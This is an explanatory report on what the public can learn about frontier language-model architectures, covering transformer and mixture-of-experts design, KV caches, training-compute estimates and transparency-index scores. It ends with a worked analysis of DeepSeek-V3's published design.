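# What the Public Knows about Frontier AI Architecture: Open-Weight Publication and Closed Development

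## What model architecture is and how outsiders learn about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The architecture is the design those numbers fit into. It consists of the model's layers, how they connect, how the model relates one word to the others, and the model's size.

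Developers differ in how much of this they make public. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Meta in the United States have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer these closed models only through products or an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. A closed lab is a developer whose strongest models are closed, even if it also releases smaller open-weight ones. Most frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, are closed. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four. Outsiders therefore know most about the designs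 of models a little below the top.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Before a transformer processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026), a primer for mathematicians, lists the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. A table of learned numbers, called the embedding, gives each token a vector of 8,192 numbers. The vector's length is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

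The vector then passes through 80 layers, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token it may attend to, divides by the square root of the key's length *d*, and converts the results into weights that add up to one (the softmax function). The output is the sum of the values *v*, each multiplied by its weight:

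output = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d) × vⱼ

In this way, the vector for "it" in a passage about a dog can take in information from the earlier word "dog". In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Many of these attention computations, called heads, run in parallel. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in every layer.

The feed-forward part multiplies each token's vector separately by further learned matrices, with a nonlinear function between them. The model adds each part's output to its input. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector's 8,192 numbers into about 128,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

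Depth (the number of layers), width (the hidden dimension) and the type of attention are architectural choices, and in a simple transformer the first two nearly determine the model's size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a formula for models of conventional proportions, which have about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside the embedding. Meta's Llama 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so the formula gives 64 billion parameters. That is close to the 70 billion in the model's name, even though its proportions are not quite conventional.

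### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Llama 3 70B is a dense model, meaning each token passes through all of every layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in place of the single feed-forward part of a layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes the steps. A small learned component, the router, computes a score for every expert from the token's vector. The model runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Some designs also have a shared expert that every token passes through.

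An MoE model thus has two parameter counts. Its total parameters determine how much memory it fills, and its active parameters, those used for each token, determine most of the arithmetic. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones, and each token uses eight of its 384 routed experts. If one forty-eighth of the routed experts' parameters are active at a time, roughly 21 billion of the active parameters are in those experts and 11 billion are in the parts that every token uses.

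Designers can change these quantities independently. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, the number of layers fell from 92 to 78, while the width rose from 5,120 to 6,144 and the number of experts from 160 to 256. Total parameters more than doubled, from 355 billion to 744 billion, but active parameters rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion.

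### The KV cache

Every new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing them at each step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which gives 163,840 numbers per token, or about a third of a megabyte at two bytes per number. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes up 33 gigabytes, for one user. The figure would be eight times higher if Meta had not made groups of eight query heads share one key-value head, an arrangement known as grouped-query attention.

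Much recent work on architecture is aimed at shrinking this cache or reading less of it. DeepSeek's latent attention stores one compressed vector per token in place of separate keys and values. Other designs let some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, select a few earlier tokens for each query, or compress earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 publicly documented releases by attention design. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed different designs, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. The sample is curated, so these proportions are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Still, the designs do vary, which makes it harder to reason from open models to closed ones because there is no single standard design to assume.

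### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. It is the figure that regulators and forecasters most often want, and a rule of thumb gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4. In its guidelines for AI developers under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the formula for dense models, where the active and total parameter counts are the same. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

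For an MoE model, the rule should use the active parameter count, because experts that a token skips do no arithmetic for it. Using the total count would overstate the answer for Kimi K2 by a factor of 32. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats that work as minor when the text is shorter than about twelve times the hidden dimension, or about 98,000 tokens for a hidden dimension of 8,192.

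Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission applies this method to a model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming half of peak speed, it gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

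### What architecture does not include

The compute formula uses one number from the architecture and one from the training data, and a developer can publish either without the other. A developer can also describe its training method without fully documenting the architecture. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 is largely about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good answers. Tan and colleagues had to leave the model unclassified because Moonshot had not separately documented its attention design.

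Capability, meaning what the finished model can do, does not follow from the architecture either. Alibaba made Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model, by further training its general model Qwen3-Next 80B, and the two have exactly the same architecture. Nanbeige 4.1 3B, a small Chinese model, has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 3.2 3B, and Raschka attributes most of its improvement over the previous Nanbeige model to additional training. Copying a model's architecture therefore will not reproduce its scores, and high scores are weak evidence of an unusual architecture.

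### Technical reports and downloadable weights

A technical report is a developer's own paper on a model. It may describe the architecture in full or, like OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, give almost no detail about it. A good report includes facts that aren't in a model's downloadable files, such as the number of training tokens, the chip-hours, and the alternatives the developer tried and dropped. Readers have to take most of these on trust because few could afford to repeat the training. But if a report gives active parameters, tokens and chip-hours, readers can estimate training compute from the parameters and tokens, then check that it roughly agrees with an estimate from the chip-hours.

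Outsiders need to trust the developer far less when they can download the weights. The weights normally come with code that runs the model and a configuration file that lists the hidden dimension and the number of layers, heads and experts. Anyone can count the parameters, and if the file gave the wrong hidden dimension, the weights would not load. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model of February 2026, came without a detailed technical report, but Raschka could describe its 230 billion parameters and plain grouped-query attention. Outsiders can also rerun the developer's capability tests, but they cannot confirm that the developer's paid service runs the same weights.

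The files do not contain the designers' reasons. Raschka can only assume that Z.ai gave GLM-5 fewer layers than its predecessor to make it cheaper and faster to run. The files also lack the training data, and this is where an open-weight model differs from an open-source one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

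Few well-known releases come near that. Of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026, none included the data recipe the definition requires. (Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside this result, but the requirement for information about data comes from the AI definition.) The finding covers only prominent models, not all open releases. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists several developers that release weights, data and code together, including the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo, which Lambert helped build, and EleutherAI with Pythia. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia releases much but not all of their data.

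A permissive licence covers what people may do with a model's weights, but it does not cover how the developer produced them. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that this does not mean the models meet its AI definition.

The weights and code are enough to learn a model's architecture, so the missing training data hardly matters for that purpose. It matters a great deal for explaining why a model is good and for estimating its training compute, which depends on a token count that outsiders must take from the developer.

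### Partial statements, leaks and measurement

Outsiders have no file to inspect for a closed model, though sometimes a single figure is public. For example, Raschka gives the size of Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba never released as an open-weight model, as one trillion parameters. Nobody outside Alibaba can verify this by counting them. Even if the figure is exact, the compute formula can't be applied without the number of active parameters.

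The value of a leak depends on what was leaked. Outsiders can inspect a leaked weight file in the same way as an official release, though its origin may be uncertain. A leaked number is only as reliable as its source, and articles that repeat it from that source add no further evidence.

Outsiders can measure some properties of a model through its API, the only route that does not depend on the word of the developer or an informant. This has given exact answers for one architectural quantity, the hidden dimension, which is the length of the model's hidden vector. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the last step of the transformer, in which a matrix turns the hidden vector into a much longer list of scores. If the hidden dimension is *h*, every list of scores the model can produce is a combination of the same *h* basic patterns,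 however large the vocabulary. An outsider who gathers more than *h* such lists can find *h* by counting the independent patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra.

The method found a hidden dimension of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. It also recovered the whole final matrix of both models for under $20, up to certain symmetries (different matrices that would produce the same scores). Carlini and colleagues also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

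These are old models, and the attack works only while the API reveals enough about the scores, and the provider controls how much it reveals. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) also shows that if a model passes its information through a narrower nonlinear component before the last layer, the count of independent patterns overstates how much the hidden vector carries. Knowing the width narrows the range of plausible sizes for a dense model, by the 12 × layers × width² rule, but it reveals almost nothing about the total size of an MoE model, because designers can add experts without changing the width. To estimate the total size of a closed model, outsiders have to compare its behaviour with that of models of known size, most of which are open-weight.

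## The GPT-4 report and why closed labs withhold architecture

OpenAI used to publish its designs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-3, gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters and listed its 96 layers, its hidden dimension of 12,288 and the 96 attention heads in each layer. It also reported that about 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia.

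Readers can check GPT-3's published figures against one another. The formula 12 × layers × width² gives 174 billion parameters, close to the reported 175 billion. Using the reported count and 300 billion training tokens, 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³. OpenAI kept the weights private, so GPT-3 was a closed model with a public architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer that accepts text and images. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI withheld the rest of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and details of the training method. It cited only "the competitive landscape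 and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reason. The sizes people quote for GPT-4 come from a leak.

OpenAI kept the compute out of its graphs as well. Its researchers had trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, L is the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and a, b and c are constants. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. A graph like this would normally show the amount of compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers could therefore judge the forecast without learning how much compute GPT-4 used.

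The company also promised to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Such disclosure is private, like the access Anthropic later gave the evaluator METR, and adds little to what the public knows.

### What closed labs disclose in 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-4 report in 2023 with a system card, a document about a model's risks and safeguards. Closed labs still release system cards with new models, and these cover testing in much more depth than construction. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned four of the five points for describing safeguards and three of the five for risks, but neither earned any of the nine points for compute.

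A year later, developers had still not published a training-compute figure for any model that had led the field, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Outside researchers do not have even a rough estimate for almost all the leading models of the past year.

### The competitive argument

OpenAI did not explain its competitive reason for withholding GPT-4's architecture, but the usual argument in other industries is that publishing a design idea helps rivals more than it helps the publisher. Rivals can copy the idea for much less than it cost to develop, and a lead of even a few months is worth money. Secrecy also protects the idea better than a patent would.

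Other companies have been more explicit. For 27 of the 100 items in the index, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". For training data, Google cited data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful text where a developer will collect it. For compute and architecture, it cited trade secrets and reverse engineering. It wrote that compute and parameter figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and the data.

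Google is right that anyone who knows a model's training compute and its number of training tokens can solve for the active parameters. But the compute figure alone reveals only the product of active parameters and tokens, so Google's objection is much weaker against publishing just that figure.

The public has little evidence of what it costs to find a design idea. Only two companies in the index, IBM and the business AI company Writer, disclosed what they had spent on their models. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for testing settings. But Granite is a small model, and adjusting settings is cheaper than inventing a new kind of layer, so these figures are a poor guide to what a frontier lab spends on design.

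Copying is easier to document. Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the latent attention that DeepSeek published. In both cases the rivals still had to train their own models.

### Whether secrets stay secret

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for about 20 years, but the owner has to publish it. A patent on a model design would also be difficult to enforce, because nobody outside a closed lab can see whether its models use the design. Google holds a US patent on the transformer's attention mechanism, and the other major labs use transformers anyway. Secrecy requires no publication, but trade-secret law does not protect against a competitor who arrives at the same idea independently.

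Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, listed first and last on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, now its main competitor. Former employees remember which experiments failed, even though confidentiality agreements can stop them from taking documents. Hiring probably spreads the main ideas among the closed labs well before anyone else learns them. If so, secrecy hides architecture more effectively from academics and the public than from competitors.

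Rivals can also find the same ideas without hiring anyone. They use similar chips and face the same problems, such as a growing KV cache, so they are likely to try similar solutions. In January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, the OpenAI research executive Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier and had not published its method. Those ideas concerned training, and an architectural secret might last for a longer or shorter time.

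### What a lead of a few months is worth

The competitive argument still holds despite leaks and rediscovery if a lab can profit from an idea within a few months. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. PitchBook sees Anthropic's lasting advantage in Claude Code, a programming product that customers have built into their own systems and would find hard to replace. But a short lead can still win customers who stay after the lead is gone.

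Recent revenue figures suggest how much money is at stake. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers this growth slow by the company's standards and attributes it partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' models. Seasonal demand and other causes may also have contributed. But at this scale, ten percentage points of quarterly growth amount to about $1.2 billion in revenue.

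Mowshowitz analyses Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A lead would be worth more if AI were improving AI, because a better model would speed up research on the next one.

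In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) cites another warning from the filing, that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and scale faster. A disclosure law that bound only Western labs would raise the same concern, although several of their Chinese competitors already publish their architectures voluntarily.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Six months is the low end of PitchBook's range for how long a lead takes to halve. The competitive argument supports a delay more directly than permanent secrecy, since an idea loses its commercial value once rivals have it.

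### Whether architecture matters enough to hide

All this assumes that a better architecture makes a large difference. One common view is that compute and data matter more, in which case a lab would lose little by publishing its designs. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler et al., 2026) attributes AI progress to growing compute and better know-how, including architecture and training methods. Labs do not publish their compute, and independent estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes or how valuable the undisclosed designs are.

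OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from compute alone, but it held the training method fixed. Its curve shows what additional compute achieves with that one method. A better architecture would have produced a different curve, so the forecast does not support the compute view.

Designs would still be valuable if compute turned out to be the main driver. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a design that achieved the same results with 1% less compute would save about $8 billion. A lab gains more from an efficient architecture when it spends more on chips, and a rival with few chips can do little with the same idea.

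The competitive argument is therefore strongest for keeping a new compute-saving idea from rivals with comparable hardware for a period of months. It doesn't justify keeping an old design secret after competitors have overtaken it, unless the lab's current models still use that design. It also leaves out the benefits of publishing, such as recruitment and outside improvements, which matter more to some developers than to others.

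### The safety argument

The GPT-4 report doesn't explain the safety reason either. The simplest version of the argument is that architectural details would help other people build equally capable models, some of those people would be careless or malicious, and the harm they caused would outweigh the benefit of outside scrutiny. Another version is that if each lab's discoveries reached all the others at once, capabilities would advance faster and leave less time for safety work.

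Publishing an architecture is a much smaller step than publishing weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model immediately, or train it further to remove its safeguards. Someone with only the architecture still has to collect the data and pay for the training, which a small criminal group could not do for a frontier model. A government or a large company could, but it could also hire people who know the field. So secrecy about architecture mainly hinders organisations that have plenty of chips but lack expertise, and there are probably few of those.

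Open-weight releases further reduce the benefit of withholding architecture. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models match closed ones on long tasks about 4.4 months later. Because the architecture of open models is public, a closed lab can protect only the design features that those models lack.

The argument about pace is stronger, because a few months could matter if AI is advancing quickly. Like the competitive argument, it depends on how much progress comes from know-how and how much from chips, which is unknown. Publication could speed up every lab if know-how drives most of the progress, but it would change the pace very little if chips do.

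Secrecy also creates a safety risk. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so progress that depends on compute is likely to meet physical limits. Bachler points out that know-how has no such bottleneck, so progress that depends on it could be fast and leave governments little time to react. A government that cannot tell whether compute or know-how is driving progress will find it harder to judge how much time it has. This is a reason for labs to publish how much compute they use in training, which they could do without describing their models' architecture.

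Google makes a narrower security claim in its answers to the index, that published numbers could help "bad actors" work out more of its approach and find vulnerabilities. Wan and colleagues note that eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their weights from theft. They argue that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security. A general account of security measures reveals less than a full architecture would, but the example shows that labs can safely publish some technical information on a sensitive subject.

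Commercial interest and the safety argument both give labs a reason to withhold architecture, so outsiders can't easily tell which one motivates a lab. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, but that he expected safety to become more important. In its standard answer to the index in 2025, Anthropic cited only competition and intellectual property. The safety argument could still be correct, but a lab's silence about architecture is weak evidence that it is concerned about safety.

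### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The December 2025 edition of the index is still the latest. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 possible disclosures about its flagship model, with one point for each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour, compute and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its properties, capabilities, risks and release, and the last 36 cover its use after release, from usage statistics to whistleblower policies. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

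Four of the indicators make up a category called model information:

- basic properties, which include the types of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture
- a detailed description of the architecture
- the earlier models from which the developer derived this one
- the time and compute that the model needs for a stated task on stated hardware

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four points. A company that scored zero may still have disclosed some information, because listing a model's inputs and outputs but not its size earns no point for basic properties.

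| Developer and flagship model | Weights | 2024 score | 2025 score | Model information, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | open | 64 | 95 | 4 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | closed | 56 | 72 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | open | 75 | 66 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | closed | 51 | 46 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | closed | 47 | 41 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | closed | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | closed | 49 | 35 | 0 |
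| DeepSeek, R1 | open | – | 32 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | open | 60 | 31 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | open | – | 26 | 3 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | closed | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | closed | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | closed | – | 14 | 0 |

Five companies earned the point for describing their architecture in detail, and the scores imply that these were the five open-weight developers. IBM earned all four points. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned three, and the one they missed must have been for running time and compute, which only IBM and Writer earned. So none of the eight closed developers described its architecture in detail. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's single point was for naming the earlier models behind Claude 4.

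### How much transparency fell

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' announcement of the result on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that the criteria had changed.

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall comes from changes in the set of companies scored. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by another 8.5 points. The five companies that left the index after 2024 had scored above average, and their departure accounts for the remaining 3 points or so.

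Stricter criteria also explain some of the 6-point fall. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and produced the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. In 2024, for instance, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked on in the later stages of training. Unless someone rescores the 2025 models by the 2024 criteria, nobody can say how much of the fall reflects a real loss of information.

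Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers compiled their entries from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could include previously unpublished information.

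Some companies' scores also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's flagship model was open-weight in the earlier edition and closed in the 2025 one. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

Some companies clearly disclosed less than before, whatever the criteria. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed the corpus size (1.2 trillion tokens) and training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) for its earlier model, but gave neither figure for the new one.

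The example from Meta is less convincing. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million chip-hours on H100s, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial loss because Meta left out the number of chips. But estimating compute requires chip-hours, and the number of chips alone is not enough. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the 2025 figure works out to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama 4 models together.

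Data scores may rise in later editions because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers designed some of their new indicators to match the official template. The Act does not require developers to publish their architecture.

### Why open weights do not guarantee transparency

Open-weight developers averaged 50 points in 2025 and closed developers averaged 35. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to 39. The gap was widest for the resources used to build the models. For example, four of the five open-weight developers disclosed the size of their training data, while Writer was the only closed developer to do so.

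DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, despite publishing their weights and architectures. Many of the indicators cover information that weights don't contain, such as who uses a model or what the developer does when someone misuses it. Neither company earned a point for usage data, information about the model's impact or monitoring after release. Alibaba earned none for risks, and DeepSeek earned one of five. DeepSeek did better than most on compute, with four of the nine points, because its disclosures included the hardware and the length of the final training run. The two companies received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators.

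Both scores may be somewhat too low. The researchers compiled the entries themselves and acknowledge that they may have missed material, although a Chinese speaker on the team made an extra search. Some indicators may also fit American practice better than Chinese. But on six items that depend only on public material, such as open weights or a change log, the companies that did not report on themselves averaged 3.5 points out of six, against 4.6 for those that wrote their own reports. This suggests that non-participants as a group do publish less.

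The total score is a poor measure of how much a company discloses about architecture. Only two of the 100 indicators directly concern architecture, and each has the same weight as the indicator on water use. Anthropic scored 14 points more than DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had published its architecture in full and Anthropic had published almost nothing about its own.

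## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what a published model lets outsiders work out

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, together with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report includes most of what OpenAI had left out of the GPT-4 report: the model's dimensions, the number of training tokens, the hardware and the chip-hours. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. R1 has the same architecture as V3 and differs only in its later training. DeepSeek described that training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and published a longer account in *Nature* in September 2025.

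Newer models, including DeepSeek's own, have since overtaken V3 and R1. The two are still a good test of how much outsiders can learn from publication, because many people doubted DeepSeek's figures and tried to check them.

### How V3 shrinks the KV cache

V3 has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. Each layer has 128 attention heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers per head. Standard attention would store a key and a value for every head:

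2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer

V3 instead uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, V2. A learned matrix compresses the token's 7,168 numbers into a latent vector of 512. Further matrices can expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads, so the software stores only the latent vector and one additional key of 64 numbers that all the heads share:

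512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer

That is about 57 times fewer.

The software doesn't have to expand the latent vectors while it generates text. The dot product of a query with an expanded key equals the dot product of a transformed query with the latent vector, so the software can transform the one new query and leave thousands of stored vectors as they are. A transformer also needs information about the order of the tokens, which V3 encodes by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position. If the expanded keys were rotated, the query would need a different transformation for every position, so DeepSeek put the position information in the small additional key.

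*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares V3's cache with those of two dense models that use grouped-query attention. The table adds figures for two hypothetical versions of V3, calculated from its dimensions. All figures assume two bytes per number.

| Model | Numbers per token per layer | Layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 with standard attention (hypothetical) | 32,768 | 61 | 3,998 KB |
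| V3 with 8 key-value heads (hypothetical) | 2,048 | 61 | 250 KB |
| V3 as released | 576 | 61 | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB |

The factor of 57 therefore slightly overstates the benefit of latent attention. Grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads would have cut V3's cache by a factor of 16, and latent attention saves a further factor of 3.6. Llama 3.1 405B stores about seven times as much per token as V3, but a factor of two comes from having twice as many layers. The saving is still large in practice. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes of cache in V3, compared with 33 in the much smaller Llama 3 70B.

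Latent attention saves memory but requires more arithmetic. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, while Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 50,000. Raschka adds that the design is harder to implement and serve than grouped-query attention, although it can give better results for the same memory saving. DeepSeek's own experiments with V2 showed this advantage, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust them. DeepSeek has since changed the design again, and Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes the compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4.

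### Many small experts

The first three layers of V3 have ordinary feed-forward networks. Each of the other 58 layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Each token passes through the shared expert and eight of the routed ones.

The experts are small, with an inner width of 2,048. DeepSeek could have used the same number of parameters for 64 experts four times as large and sent each token to two of them. That would have allowed 2,016 pairs, whereas choosing eight experts from 256 allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Small experts can therefore specialise more narrowly, while the shared expert can learn what is useful for every token.

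Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts become overloaded while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually counter this by adding a penalty for imbalance, called an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimises. But a strong penalty makes the model worse, because it sends some tokens to less suitable experts.

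V3 relies mainly on a simpler correction. The software adds a bias to each of the router's scores before it picks the top eight experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.015 higher than an underloaded one for some token. The gap shrinks by 0.002 each step, so after eight steps the underloaded expert ranks higher. The software uses the biased scores only to select experts, and still weights their outputs by the original scores. DeepSeek reports better results with this method than with an auxiliary loss alone, though it kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

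The hardware also influenced the routing. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Links within a machine were still about four times as fast as links between machines. DeepSeek therefore spread each layer's experts over eight machines and sent each token to at most four of them.

The same dimensions give a limit on V3's speed. Zhao and colleagues imagine a system in which every chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token's vector, of about 7,000 numbers, has to travel to nine experts at one byte per number and return at two. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, this takes

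(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 billion ≈ 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches to keep the chips busy, which doubles the time per layer. Over 61 layers this comes to 14.8 milliseconds, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With links 18 times as fast, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Outsiders can't do this calculation for a closed lab's models without guessing the dimensions.

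### Predicting a second token and training in 8 bits

V3 has an extra one-layer module that predicts the token after the next one. It combines the main model's vector for the current position with the embedding of the next token and passes the result through its own layer. Errors in this second prediction count for 30% as much as errors in the main one at first, and for 10% later in training. The module is meant to get more training signal from each piece of text.

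DeepSeek can discard the module after training or keep it to generate text faster. If kept, the module predicts a token ahead, and the main model checks the prediction while it works on the next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are right and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. These figures are consistent, since each step yields one guaranteed token plus an average of 0.8 to 0.9 more.

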